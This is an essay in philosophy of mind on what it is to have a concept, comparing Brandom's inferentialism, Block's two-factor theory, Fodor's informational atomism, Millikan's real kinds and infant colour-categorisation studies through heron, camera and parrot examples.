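### What a thinker ought to infer and what she tends to infer

Inferentialists disagree about whether an inferential role consists in how a thinker should reason or in how she does. Brandom takes the first view. Other philosophers identify the role with what a mental state tends to cause, a view that also draws partly on Sellars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits him with the first explicit functionalist account of thoughts and similar states, which explains them by what they do. In Harman's version of the causal view, the content of a thought depends on its role in a person's psychology, including its links to perception and action.

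Suppose the birdwatcher misread a field guide as a child and has ever since inferred "It is a stork" from "It is a heron." On the causal view, this tendency is part of her state's actual role, so Harman would need a reason to leave it out of the state's content. Brandom can say that she is making a mistake. He can also say that she is committed to herons having kidneys, though she has never thought about it.

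The causal view is more useful to a psychologist who wants to predict what a person will do next, since behaviour depends on the inferences people make rather than those they should make. The normative view also has to explain where the norms come from. If speakers followed the rules of a language by consulting them, a learner would have to understand the language in which the rules were written before she could learn anything. Sellars answered that people who already know the rules train the learner's habits until those habits conform to the rules. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what his rule-governed moves and transitions are. The disagreement also matters for language models, since a system might have the right causal tendencies without being answerable to anyone for its claims.

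### Block's two factors

The best-known causal theory is Block's (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. Its two factors are the role a state plays inside the thinker's head and the state's relation to the things it refers to.

Block argues for the distinction with cases in which a thought's role changes but its reference doesn't, or the reverse. If Block believes "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump out of the way. If he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" but thinks he is Napoleon, he may stay where he is. The two beliefs are about the same man but play different roles. Block also imagines a teenager on Earth and her exact duplicate on a duplicate planet, each of whom thinks "Michael Jackson struts." The thought has the same effects on both teenagers, including which tickets they buy, but it refers to a different man on each planet. If the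 star on the other planet has a stuntman strut for him, only the teenager on Earth is right.

A two-factor theorist can judge reference and role separately. The camera's state might be related to herons in the way that reference requires and still lack the role that the birdwatcher's concept plays. Block also distinguishes representations that must be read or heard to be understood, such as words on a page, from those in the brain that need not be. The word "heron" on the camera's screen is the first kind.

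Two-factor theories need to explain what connects a state's inferential role to its reference. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, without such a connection, a state could have the inferential role of "heron" and refer to teapots. Block answers that the role in the head determines what a state refers to in each context, much as the meaning of "I" determines that it refers to whoever is speaking. This works well for "I", but it is harder to see what the corresponding rule for "heron" would be, and Block says that extending his points to words for natural kinds is more controversial.

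### Peacocke on "and" and "red"

Christopher Peacocke doesn't require a thinker to master a large network of inferences for every concept. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he tries to give each concept its own possession condition.

On Peacocke's account, a thinker has the concept "and" only if she finds three steps compelling: from p and q, taken separately, to "p and q", from "p and q" to p, and from "p and q" to q. She must find them compelling because of their form, without having to derive them from anything else. Someone who accepts "It is grey and it is wading" but sees no reason to accept "It is grey" lacks the concept. This account partly answers Fodor's worry that nobody could learn "and" from a rule that already uses it, because the thinker has to make the steps but doesn't have to state a rule for them.

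Some sets of steps don't define a concept. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", which lets a speaker go from p to "p tonk q" and from "p tonk q" to q. She could then go from "It is a heron" to "It is a heron tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from there to "The moon is made of cheese." Peacocke therefore also requires that we can assign the concept a meaning on which its steps never lead from truth to falsehood. We can do this for "and" but not for "tonk".

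The condition for "red" depends much more on perception. When something looks red to the thinker in what she takes to be normal conditions, she must be disposed to believe that it is red because of how it looks. She must also be disposed to judge that a thing she can't see is red if she takes it to have the physical property that makes things look red. Peacocke doesn't mention the inference from "red" to "coloured", which Brandom's parrot was supposed to need. The parrot still fails Peacocke's condition, because its squawk is not a belief held for a reason and it makes no judgements about the colour of things it can't see.

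If Peacocke is right, concepts differ in how much inference they require. Having the concept "and" consists entirely in making certain inferences, while having the concept "red" consists mostly in recognizing red things and forming beliefs on that basis. "Heron" presumably falls between them, which would explain why the reader's case is harder to judge than that of someone who can't make inferences with "and".

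### Is inference what the parrot lacks?

The parrot lacks more than inference. It doesn't believe that anything is red, it can't wonder whether the fence would look better red, and it can't combine "red" with "not". A critic could pick any of these to explain why it has no concept. Fodor would say that the parrot can't think about red things as red, and that this ability depends on a link between the mind and the world, not on any particular inference.

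An inferentialist can answer that most of these other abilities bring inference with them. A belief that had no bearing on any other belief, or on anything the believer did, would be hard to distinguish from a squawk. Someone who can think "not red" has to treat it as excluding "red", or the "not" adds nothing. This is a good answer to the critic who says that all the parrot lacks is the ability to combine ideas. It is less effective against Fodor, an atomist who denies only that the inferences are essential to having a concept. The parrot example can't settle that dispute, because the parrot has neither the inferences nor the thoughts.

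A better-trained parrot raises the opposite problem. Suppose it says "That's coloured" whenever it has said "That's red", and never says "That's green" of the same thing. It now says the right words in the right order, but few people would say that it has started to reason. Sellars, in a passage that Brandom quotes, considers the view that all material inferences are mere associations made to look like reasoning by "stolen 'therefores'". He rejects the view, but it seems to fit this parrot.

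Brandom would say that the parrot doesn't treat its first remark as a reason for its second. One sign is that it wouldn't withdraw "That's red" on learning that the thing had no colour. But a trainer could teach it to do that, and then to respond to the next challenge. Brandom explains understanding as a practical ability to tell good inferences from bad ones, so he would eventually have to grant that the parrot understands, or else say that it must also belong to a community that holds it to its claims.

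### Would any two people share a concept?

When the farmer sees a heron, he infers that his fish are in danger, while the birdwatcher infers that there may be a nest nearby. If a concept's content is its whole inferential role, they have different concepts, and so do any two people who differ in a single belief about herons. It would then be hard to explain how they could disagree about herons, or how the farmer could change his mind about them without replacing his concept. Fodor and Lepore made this the central objection to inferentialism in *Holism* (1992). Brandom's claim that a thinker needs many concepts to have any is a much milder kind of holism, because two people could each need many concepts without needing exactly the same ones.

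The obvious solution is to count only some inferences as part of a concept. The concept of a heron would then include the inference from "It is a heron" to "It is a bird", but not to "My fish are in danger". This requires distinguishing what is true because of meaning from what is true because of the facts, and Quine argued that nobody can do so in a principled way. Sellars still made the distinction, in terms of rules of inference that people can revise. As Matsui interprets him, meaning can remain continuous when these rules change as a language develops. When people stopped inferring "It is a fish" from "It is a whale", they would have changed a rule for "whale" without starting to talk about something else.

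Another suggestion is that people need only similar concepts to talk to each other. If the farmer and the birdwatcher each draw twenty conclusions from "It is a heron" and eighteen match, their concepts are similar enough. But to count "It is a bird" as a match, we have to assume that they mean the same thing by "bird", and on the view being criticized, they don't quite mean the same thing by that word either. Fodor and Lepore took this to show that similarity of content can't replace sameness of content.

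Block's second factor, reference, partly solves the problem. The farmer and the birdwatcher refer to the same birds, so they can disagree about them. But shared reference doesn't give them a shared role, and role is the factor Block needs to explain what each of them does.

Brandom can say that what follows from "It is a heron" doesn't depend on what either of them infers. The farmer may never have heard that herons lay eggs, but calling the bird a heron commits him to it. This seems the most promising reply, because it distinguishes what makes a concept the one it is from what it takes to have that concept. It also makes the theory depend even more on norms, and so on an answer to Gauker.

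### Infants and animals

Brandom reads Sellars as holding that to grasp a concept is to master the use of a word. Taken at face value, this means that animals have no concepts, and neither do babies before they learn to talk. Brandom accepts that animals are sentient, but reserves what he calls sapience for creatures that can give and ask for reasons. Following Hegel, he says that an animal can take something as food by eating it. He counts this as classifying, but not as applying a concept.

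Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "concept". If a concept is something that figures in giving and asking for reasons, then dogs unsurprisingly lack concepts, though they may still perceive and remember a great deal. Cases in which an animal seems to reason are harder. The ancient philosopher Chrysippus is said to have described a hunting dog that came to a place where three paths met, sniffed at two of them, found no scent, and ran down the third without sniffing. If the dog really combined "not this one" and "not that one" to reach its conclusion, then on the causal view its states served as premises, whether or not it could speak. Brandom would still have to deny that the dog had a concept, unless he gave up the link with language. Another explanation, which credits the dog with less reasoning, is that it tried the paths in turn and was running too fast to sniff at the last.

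Babies group animals and objects before they can speak, but an inferentialist can treat this as the kind of habit from which Sellars thought concepts develop. It is then hard to say what a child has while the concept is developing. A two-year-old may infer that a heron is a bird and that a bird can fly, but also insist that an aeroplane is a bird. She has mastered "at least some" of the inferences, as Brandom requires, but that requirement is too vague to settle whether she has mastered enough to have the concept.

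## Can a link to the world fix what is represented without inference?

Inferentialists explain a concept's meaning by what follows from it, whereas Jerry Fodor explained it by what triggers the concept. On his view, the mental symbol HERON (philosophers write concepts in capitals) means heron because it is a law of nature that herons cause people to think it, whatever else those people conclude about herons. This is the main form of atomism, called informational atomism because the symbol is supposed to carry information about herons roughly as smoke carries information about fire.

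### Locked onto herons

Fodor held that thinking is computation over symbols in an inner "language of thought". Complex symbols get their meanings from simpler ones, but the simplest must get theirs elsewhere. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, describes Fodor's answer as a "locking" theory. On this theory, a person has the concept of an elm when their brain is locked onto the property of being an elm, and the concepts of trees, leaves and roots contribute nothing to its content. In principle, someone could have the concept HERON without the concept BIRD.

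Fodor accepts that herons have to be birds, but he takes this to be a fact about the animals and not about the concept. Similarly, water has to be H₂O, yet people can think about water without having the concept of H₂O. "Bachelors are unmarried men" is harder to treat this way, because it looks true because of what "bachelor" means. Fodor's explanation is that the only way to find out whether someone is a bachelor is to find out whether he is an unmarried man. There are many ways to find out whether something is a dog, so no single connection seems to belong to the meaning of "dog".

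Jacob doubts that a law of nature could connect bachelors with thoughts about them. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that instant, however far away she was, and no signal had to reach her. Being a widow is a legal status, and it doesn't seem to cause anything the way being a heron does. Someone who thinks "She is a widow" has usually inferred it from the beliefs that she was married to Socrates and that he is dead. Jacob would therefore exempt legal concepts and the days of the week from Fodor's theory.

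Logical concepts raise a similar problem, since nothing in the world seems to correspond to "and" in the way that herons correspond to HERON. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, accepts much of Fodor's theory but adds rules of inference that help to fix content. He finds no principled line between logical concepts and others, so he allows such rules for both. This brings back Quine's question of which inferences are part of a concept's meaning. Horsey answers that whether a person's mind contains a particular rule is a psychological matter, even if philosophers can't settle it by reflection.

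Fodor resisted such additions because he wanted psychology to have laws, for instance about what people do when they want water and believe there is some in the cup. Such a law can cover different people only if they share the belief. The holism objection was that people would never share a belief if its content depended on everything else they believed.

Fodor accepted that people use inference to identify things. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can ask a botanist, which he called "the use of experts as instruments". Telescopes help connect astronomers' thoughts to the stars, but they aren't part of what "star" means. The reader who has never seen a heron could be locked onto herons through books and birdwatchers. For Fodor, her inferences would help maintain that connection without giving HERON its meaning.

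### Heron, or heron-or-crane?

Suppose the birdwatcher sometimes mistakes a crane for a heron in the mist, so cranes in mist also cause HERON. If a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, HERON means "heron or crane in mist", and her judgement about the crane was correct. Adding an "or" to what the symbol means can turn any mistake into a correct judgement in this way, so the theory makes error impossible. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

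A symbol can have unwanted causes even when nobody has made a mistake. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, points out that a thought about platypuses can lead to a thought about cows, but COW doesn't mean "cow or thought about a platypus". This is a difficulty for theories that count only what causes the symbol in normal conditions. Good light and a clear view might rule out the crane as a cause, but one thought can lead to another in normal conditions too.

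Fred Dretske proposed that learning determines what a state represents. While a teacher is training someone to recognise herons, she makes sure that only herons set off the new state. The state acquires the function of indicating herons, so a crane that sets it off later causes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains Fodor's objection. A crane in the mist on the last day of training would also have set off the state, so the training gives no reason to say that the learner acquired a state for herons rather than one for herons or cranes in mist. The teacher meant to teach the learner about herons, but the theory can't rely on her intention, because it is supposed to explain how thoughts like hers get their content. An engineer who says that his camera was meant to detect herons may be right, but he is likewise relying on his own concept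 of a heron.

Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. Cranes set off HERON only because herons do. If herons stopped setting it off, cranes would stop as well. But if the birdwatcher learned to tell the two apart, cranes would stop and herons would go on as before. According to the theory, a symbol means heron if it meets three conditions:

- It is a law that herons cause the symbol.
- If anything else causes it, that connection depends on the connection with herons, and the connection with herons doesn't depend on it.
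- The dependence holds at a given time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made the dogs salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivating doesn't mean food.

The camera may well fail the second condition. Suppose it responds to a grey body and a long neck, so that herons and cranes both set it off. An engineer could retrain it to ignore any bird with a heron's black head stripe, and cranes would still set it off, because their link to the state never depended on herons. On Fodor's theory, the state would not mean heron. It might mean something about the shape and colour the two birds share, if anything meets the conditions.

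### Why would cranes depend on herons?

The dependence sounds right for the birdwatcher because she applies HERON to the crane when she takes it for a heron. But that explanation assumes that HERON already means heron, which is what the dependence was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics have made this objection. Without the appeal to meaning, it is hard to see why everything else that causes the same event in the brain should depend on herons to do so. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that a well-placed electrode could presumably produce the event directly. That connection wouldn't depend on herons, so the second condition would fail for almost any concept.

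Another question is why HERON means the bird and not the image it makes on the eye. Herons trigger the symbol by producing such images, and the same image would trigger it without a heron, so the symbol's link to herons seems to depend on its link to the image. Fodor replied, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, that the link to herons doesn't depend on any particular set of images. With the right background beliefs, a birdwatcher can detect a heron from a footprint, a feather or a text message from a friend. Almost anything could lead her to HERON, and Fodor thought a simple symbol couldn't mean such an open-ended list of things.

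Fodor's reply depends on the birdwatcher's ability to infer one thing from another, so it doesn't apply to the camera. The camera's software assigns a score to every possible image, and the images that score highly enough form a fixed set, even if it is far too large to write down. The reply therefore gives us no reason to say that the camera's state represents birds rather than images of a certain sort. It also gives inference a larger role in the birdwatcher's case than one might expect from an atomist. Her inferences may not be part of what HERON means, but their variety keeps HERON from meaning an image.

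Boghossian uses the same variety of background beliefs against Fodor. Someone might see a currawong, an Australian bird that looks like a magpie, and think "magpie" because he believes there are no currawongs in Australia, or even because the Pope said so. Boghossian argues that asymmetric dependence, properly spelled out, requires a possible situation in which only magpies could cause MAGPIE. To describe one, a theorist would have to exclude every background belief that could let something else cause it, without using any notion of belief or meaning. Boghossian concludes that nobody could ever be sure of having excluded them all. Fodor can reply that a fact about dependence may hold even if nobody can verify it, but Boghossian has another argument that doesn't depend on what we can know.

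He imagines a liquid, ABC, that differs from water only under gravity too strong for a human to survive long enough to test it. Lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC, so it sometimes causes people to think WATER. People can't respond to one liquid without responding to the other, and neither connection depends asymmetrically on the other. Yet most of us would say that "water" refers only to H₂O and that ABC is an impurity, like fool's gold in a sample of gold. Fodor had suggested that a symbol can mean only what has actually caused it. That would exclude ABC if it existed only on Pluto, but not if it was in the rivers. This condition would also mean that nobody could have a simple concept of a unicorn.

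The birdwatcher faces a version of this problem even without strange chemistry. Whatever causal connection she has with herons, she also has with undetached heron parts. A commentator in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* makes the same point about cows.

### Keeping track of a real kind

Ruth Millikan begins by asking why anyone would need a concept of herons. In *Thoughts of Real Kinds*, she defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a reason. Herons have common ancestors, so a person who sees one heron eat a frog has some reason to expect the next one to eat frogs. A person who finds that one red triangle is sweet has no reason to expect the next one to be sweet. Chairs and McDonald's restaurants are also real kinds, because people copy them from earlier ones. A dog that doesn't bark is still a dog, because the members of a real kind don't all need to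 share any one property.

A concept of a real kind lets a person learn something on one occasion and use it on another. To do this, she has to recognise the kind when she meets it again, even if it looks quite different. The birdwatcher may see a heron standing in the reeds one day and hear one calling at night a week later. If she can identify both as herons, she can apply what she learned from the first to the second. Having many ways to identify herons helps her, but none of them defines herons, even for her. Some people recognise red pines by the bark and others by the needles, and they can all think about red pines. So far this is close to Fodor's view, since no particular belief is essential to having the concept.

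Millikan explains mistakes differently. A person who can walk sometimes trips, but we don't describe her ability as an ability to walk or trip. To identify an ability, we have to know how it developed as well as what its owner would do now. People's ability to recognise water developed through dealings with water, so their thoughts are about water even if a liquid on another planet would fool them. This might also deal with the traces of ABC in the rivers, because water, rather than ABC, made the ability worth having. The content comes from the ability's job of finding the same kind again, and being fooled by a crane in the mist is a failure to do that job well.

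A state's exact function can be hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so the neurons spread through the population. But the neurons also fire at things that look like dogs. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that the neurons' function is to indicate dogs, because it is dogs that eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar objects that, by the same reasoning, the neurons might indicate a certain sort of predator. The farmer's sprinkler has the same problem. It protects his fish by spraying herons, not decoys, which is a reason to say that its state represents herons and not a heron-like look. But the benefit would be explained at least as well if the state represented fish-eating birds.

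Even if Millikan is right about the sprinkler's content, the sprinkler doesn't have a concept on her account. To see depth, the brain represents small differences between what the two eyes receive, but a child with good depth perception has no concept of those differences. Millikan says we should call a representation a thought only if it has "somewhat versatile uses" and isn't dedicated to a single function. She also says that having a concept involves more than being able to recognise things.

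Millikan argues that speech is a medium of perception, much like light or sound. On this view, someone who understands and believes the words "There is a heron on the pond" has identified a heron through the speaker, just as she might have identified it by its call. The reader can therefore identify herons through what she reads, as she has been doing all along. People can acquire concepts of Socrates and molybdenum in the same way, without being able to recognise either directly.

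### Pet fish

If identifying things matters this much, perhaps some concepts require an ability to recognise their instances. Many philosophers have thought this about RED. Fodor denied that any concepts are recognitional, even RED. His argument starts from the fact that concepts combine. Someone who has BROWN and COW can think about brown cows, and this is how people can have indefinitely many thoughts with a limited stock of concepts.

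Abilities to recognise things don't combine in the same way. A person might be excellent at recognising good examples of pets, such as dogs and cats, and of fish, such as trout, but poor at recognising good examples of pet fish. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish, but it is not a typical pet or a typical fish. Fodor also imagined a night-flying bluebird, a blue bird that sings after dark. One needs daylight to see that it is blue and darkness to hear it sing. He concluded that recognition can't be part of what any concept is, because concepts must combine and recognition doesn't.

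Fodor used a similar argument against inferentialism. *Why Rationalist Compositionality Won't Go Away (Either)* (Verdejo, 2009) quotes him as saying that all sorts of things can be true of brown cows that aren't true of brown things or cows in general. The farmer may think that old herons are too slow to catch his fish, though he doesn't think this of old things or of herons. So the inferences he makes with OLD HERON don't all come from OLD and HERON. If both arguments work, neither recognition nor inference can fix the content of a concept, which leaves only the link to the world.

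The argument against recognition seems to go wrong at its last step. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, grants that recognition doesn't combine. Suppose that nobody can have RED without being able to recognise red things. Anyone who has RED APPLE must have RED, and so must be able to recognise red things. It doesn't follow that she needs a further ability to recognise red apples, built from her abilities to recognise red things and apples. Someone with the concept of a water tank must have the concept of water and so, on this view, must be able to recognise water, but she needn't be able to recognise a water tank. Reference does have to combine. RED refers to red things and APPLE to apples, and together they determine what RED APPLE refers to.

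Fodor needed a stronger principle, that every condition for having a part is also a condition for having the whole, and vice versa. In an interview with Jönsson and Brinck (2005), he worried that it would be trivial to require only that the meaning of the whole be some function of the meanings of the parts, because "functions are cheap". Recanati's requirement isn't trivial in this way, because it concerns what the concepts refer to. Jacob, following Paul Horwich, also argues that the strong principle would defeat Fodor's own theory. No dog is naturally blue, so nobody's brain has ever locked onto blue dogs, yet people can easily think about them. If every condition for having DOG were also a condition for having BLUE DOG, locking couldn't be a condition for having DOG. Fodor might reply that a law can hold for things that don't exist, as he says of unicorns, but Recanati's objection would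 still stand.

Reference alone can't fully account for content either. Verdejo points out that if only reference mattered, the concept of Hesperus and Phosphorus would have the same content as the concept of Phosphorus and Phosphorus, since both names refer to the planet Venus. He wants inferential roles to combine as well as references. Fodor distinguished such concepts by their symbols and said that their content was the same. On his view, the birdwatcher who doesn't know that grey herons are *Ardea cinerea* has two symbols with the same content. If she wants to photograph *Ardea cinerea*, she may still walk past a grey heron, and the content of her thoughts doesn't explain this because it is the same for both symbols. Fodor treated cases like hers as exceptions to the laws of psychology, bordering on irrationality, but as Jacob says, not knowing that two things are the same isn't irrational.

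Dahlgrün (2010), in *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions*, rejects Fodor's argument against recognitional concepts as fallacious, but thinks philosophers should abandon the notion anyway. Philosophers who think that concepts come from perception need the notion of a perceptually based concept, which Dahlgrün argues is unrelated to that of a recognitional concept. Even those who keep the notion of a recognitional concept would have little reason to apply it to the camera, because they say that an ability to recognise things is necessary for having certain concepts, not that it is sufficient.

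### A link is not yet a thought

Under atomism, no particular inference is essential to a concept, but that doesn't make the camera's state a concept. Fodor's view seems to allow for a mind whose only concept is HERON, but even that mind would have to think with it. According to Horsey, one of the conditions Fodor called "non-negotiable" is that concepts act as causes and effects in the mind. In Fodor's view, they do this as parts of beliefs and desires.

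According to Robert Rupert's theory of natural-kind concepts, a simple symbol for a natural kind refers to the kind that sets it off most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of encounters, rather than most often. Suppose the camera's state has come on for 90 out of 100 herons and 200 out of 1,000 cranes. Cranes have set it off more often, but herons have done so 90 per cent of the time and cranes only 20 per cent, so the state would refer to herons if Rupert's theory applied to it. However, the theory applies only to terms in a language of thought, and the percentages give no reason to think that the camera's state is one.

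A person can have a concept without using it. McGinn gives the example of someone who avoids thinking about a subject because she finds it painful. She still has the concept, and it would be part of her thought if she let herself think about the subject. The camera's state, by contrast, could occur a million times, with no such avoidance, without becoming part of a belief that there is a heron by the river or a wish that there were not.

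An engineer who wanted to satisfy an atomist would therefore have to build much of what an inferentialist asks for, so that the state could combine with others and affect what the system did next. The atomist and the inferentialist would still disagree about some of the resulting systems. Suppose a system could combine its state for herons with any other, but concluded from "It is a heron" that the thing was a fish, had scales and breathed water. As long as herons caused the state in the right way, Fodor could say that the system had the concept of a heron and many false beliefs about herons. Brandom, who thinks inferences make up the concept, would ask which of them the system had mastered.

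## Do infants and animals represent kinds without concepts?

Fodor and Brandom both require a concept to play some part in thought, so a state that represents a kind but plays no such part would not be a concept. Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that young babies have such states. Babies of four months and older see colours in categories such as red and blue, but between about six and eleven months they don't normally use those categories in thinking. If both claims are true, a baby can see a ball as red without using, and perhaps without having, a concept of red.

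Block uses "concept" to mean a representation that functions in thought and reasoning. He accepts that some people will want to call babies' colour categories concepts too, but he thinks this would hide the difference between a category a creature can reason with and one it can't.

His opponents hold that seeing a thing as belonging to a category requires a concept of that category. The philosopher Gareth Evans had earlier pointed out that people can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. His argument doesn't refute their view, because they can agree that seeing an exact shade requires no concept and still hold that seeing it *as blue* does.

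### How babies divide up colours

The wavelengths in a rainbow change smoothly, but people see bands. Two colours on either side of a band's edge look more different than two colours inside the band, even when the pairs are equally far apart by some objective measure. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Block thinks it happens because the visual system represents the colour of each band as well as the exact shade at each point.

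Babies can't say what they see, so psychologists time how long they look. A baby who sees the same thing repeatedly gets bored, and looks longer when something new appears. Alice Skelton and colleagues used this in 2017 to map babies' colour categories. Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* reports that they tested 179 babies aged four to six months. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like when colours are highly saturated*, which reuses the data, says the researchers chose 14 hues of equal lightness and showed 13 pairs of them to separate groups of babies. Each baby saw one hue of a pair over eight trials and then saw the other. A baby who showed no preference for the second hue was treating it as familiar.

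Maule, Skelton and Franklin (2023), in *The Development of Color Perception and Cognition*, report that the babies' responses divided the hues into five categories: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Babies can often see the difference between two hues in the same category when the hues appear together, so the grouping isn't just a failure to tell them apart. Origins of Mind's *Categorical Perception in Infancy* quotes the researchers' finding that the distance between two hues in a standard colour space did not predict whether babies would prefer the new one, so the babies weren't simply responding to larger differences. Four of the five boundaries match common boundaries between colour words in the world's languages. The exception is the boundary between green and blue, because many languages use a single word for both colours.

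*Cortical response to categorical color perception in infants investigated by near-infrared spectroscopy* (Yang, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2016) used light to measure changes in blood flow in the brains of babies aged five to seven months, looking for a categorical response to colour. The babies watched a colour alternate at one cycle a second, either between green and blue or between two greens that were just as far apart in colour space, according to the team's conference summary, *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (Kuriki, Yang and colleagues, 2016). Oxygenated blood increased selectively when the colour alternated between green and blue. This happened towards the back and sides of the brain, in a region that processes colour categories in adults, according to Chuo University (2019), but not at the very back, where visual signals first reach the cortex.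 Adults also responded more to the change between categories.

The babies had not yet learned to talk, so colour words can't explain the result. But the experiment tested only the boundary between green and blue, which Origins of Mind notes is unusual because people are especially good at telling colours apart there. The brain response may reflect how different the two colours looked, which wouldn't require any state that stood for blue in general.

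Skelton and her colleagues argued that the early pathways from the eye to the brain could account for infants' colour categories. A later study of macaques, which encode colour in the same way as humans, makes this harder to believe. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) found no categories that the monkeys shared, though one monkey had a category of its own. They conclude that shared categories depend on something like language, which is hard to reconcile with the results from babies. Results from other animals are also mixed. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* mentions several species that respond to colours in categories, but notes that researchers found no categories in baboons.

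### Categories or typical colours

The philosopher E. J. Green, in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, disputes both of Block's premises. A baby who finds blue new after repeatedly seeing green is comparing what she sees with what she remembers, so the categories may belong to her memory rather than her sight. Block counts working memory as partly cognitive. Skelton's team claimed only that babies' recognition memory for colour is categorical, and Maule and colleagues consider the evidence for that claim substantial.

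An experiment by Anna Franklin and colleagues in 2005 largely avoids this problem. They showed four-month-olds a green patch on a background that was either blue or a different green. The babies' eyes moved to the patch faster when the background was blue, although the researchers had tried to make both backgrounds equally different from the patch. The babies could see both colours at once and had no need to remember either. Green accepts that the result shows something about perception, but not that babies represent colour categories. Their visual systems might instead shift every colour towards a few typical ones.

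Suppose hue runs from 0 to 100, with a typical green at 30 and a typical blue at 70, and the visual system shifts each hue a fifth of the way towards the nearer of the two. Hues of 54 and 62 are 8 apart, but come out at 57.2 and 63.6, only 6.4 apart. Hues of 46 and 54 are also 8 apart, but the system shifts them in opposite directions, to 42.8 and 57.2, so they end up 14.4 apart. The green now stands out from the blue, yet every state in the process represents an exact hue and none represents blue in general.

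Green's account does not require the visual system to sort hues into categories, although the model of speech perception that Green uses to illustrate it does involve sorting. In that model, by Naomi Feldman and colleagues, the listener works out which category a sound probably came from. One might object that a visual system has already sorted a hue if it can tell which typical colour is nearer. But the system might just expect some hues more often than others and lean towards them when the signal is unclear. Adults' judgements lean in this way. When Bae and colleagues asked people to match a coloured square to a point on a colour wheel, people's answers drifted towards the best examples of colour words even while the square was still in view.

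Green claims only that the experiments fit both explanations, not that they refute Block's. If the alternative is right, the babies are sensitive to colour categories without representing them, so they are not an example of representing a kind without a concept. It would be harder to argue that the camera is sensitive to herons without representing them, because it has a single output for herons of every size and posture.

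### The ball that changes colour

Block's evidence that babies don't think about colour comes largely from experiments by Teresa Wilcox, in which an object passes behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects, so the same object should come out the other side. At four and a half months, babies looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out. At seven and a half months, they also looked longer when a duck went in and a truck came out. Only at eleven and a half months did they look longer when a red ball went in and a green one came out. Block concludes that the change of colour doesn't normally register in younger babies' thought.

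Younger babies respond to the colour change if they get some help first. In a later version, an experimenter first used a red cup to pour salt and an otherwise identical green cup to pound a peg. After two rounds of this, babies of nine and a half months looked longer when the red ball turned green, and after three rounds babies of seven and a half months did too. Block replies that training babies to notice colour doesn't show that they noticed it before. Green thinks it unlikely that the babies acquired concepts of red and green from a few demonstrations with cups. He argues that they probably had the concepts already and learned from the demonstrations that colour was worth attending to.

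A change of shape may also be more striking than a change of colour. Kaldy and Blaser tested this in 2009, in a study that Green says Block doesn't mention. They first found a difference in colour and a difference in shape that were equally good at attracting a nine-month-old's first look. A new group of nine-month-olds, who hadn't been shown that colour mattered, then watched an object go behind a screen for two seconds. When the screen came away, the babies looked longer if the object had changed in either colour or shape. Their surprise at the colour change lasted for three trials, while their surprise at the shape change wore off after the first.

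This is good evidence against the claim that babies under eleven months ignore colour unless someone trains them, but it doesn't show that they have concepts of colour categories. One of the objects was yellow and the other was redder, so a baby who remembered only the exact shade would have been as surprised as one who remembered that the object was yellow. A better test would compare a change from one green to another with an equally striking change from green to blue. A baby can also be surprised without drawing an inference. Green assumes that the babies' expectations involve concepts, but he does so because Block's argument needs the same assumption.

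A failure to react is weak evidence that someone lacks a concept. Block acknowledges that adults who watch several objects pass behind screens at once often miss changes in colour, even though they have colour concepts. Green adds that a baby might notice the change and not care, since things often seem to change colour when they move into shadow. Babies' looking times therefore don't establish Block's view of what babies see, though it may be right.

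### Hearing a "d"

Block also discusses phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, and these may suit his argument better than colours do. Suppose a machine plays sounds that change in even steps from "b" through "d" to "g". In the data Block presents, listeners hear every sound from about the fifth step to the eighth as a "d", though they can hear slight differences between them. They are also faster and more accurate at matching a sound to one of two others when those two are different phonemes. Yet Block says that only people who have studied some linguistics have concepts of phonemes.

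Green's alternative also applies here, since the idea of a pull towards typical examples comes from research on speech. But a listener has to tell "bad" from "dad", and shifting a sound towards a typical "d" doesn't do that. She might match the whole sound to a word she knows, but this wouldn't explain how she can repeat an invented word such as "dack" the first time she hears it. That ability is easier to explain if her auditory system has a state for "d" in general.

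As with /r/ and /l/, the listener can hear the difference but can't use that perceptual state in deliberate thought. An opponent of Block could say that the auditory system has its own concept of "d", but they would then have to call something a concept even though the listener can't think with it.

### What a dog looks like and what a dog is

There is a great deal to learn about a dog or a heron, unlike a colour or a phoneme. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, distinguishes knowing what something looks like from knowing what it is. Babies automatically learn what dogs look like by seeing them. They begin to learn what animals are by attending to what animals do, such as moving by themselves and responding to other things. Adults also have categories based on what things look like. They can easily tell male faces from female faces but can't say what information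 they use.

Babies of three months can tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, and after a dozen pictures they can tell horses from zebras. Mandler and Laraine McDonough gave older babies small, realistic models to handle, one at a time, and measured how closely the babies examined each. The babies showed no sign of distinguishing dogs from cats at seven months, began to do so at nine months, and succeeded at eleven. Yet babies in the same age range distinguished animals from vehicles, and from nine months they distinguished birds from aeroplanes, although the birds and aeroplanes all had outstretched wings.

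Babies handling the models separated animals from vehicles earlier than dogs from cats. This is surprising on the traditional view, in which a baby first forms a category of dogs from their looks, then learns facts about dogs, and later generalises to animals. Mandler concludes that concepts don't develop by adding facts to perceptual categories. She thinks babies' first concepts are broad and rather vague, and narrower ones come later.

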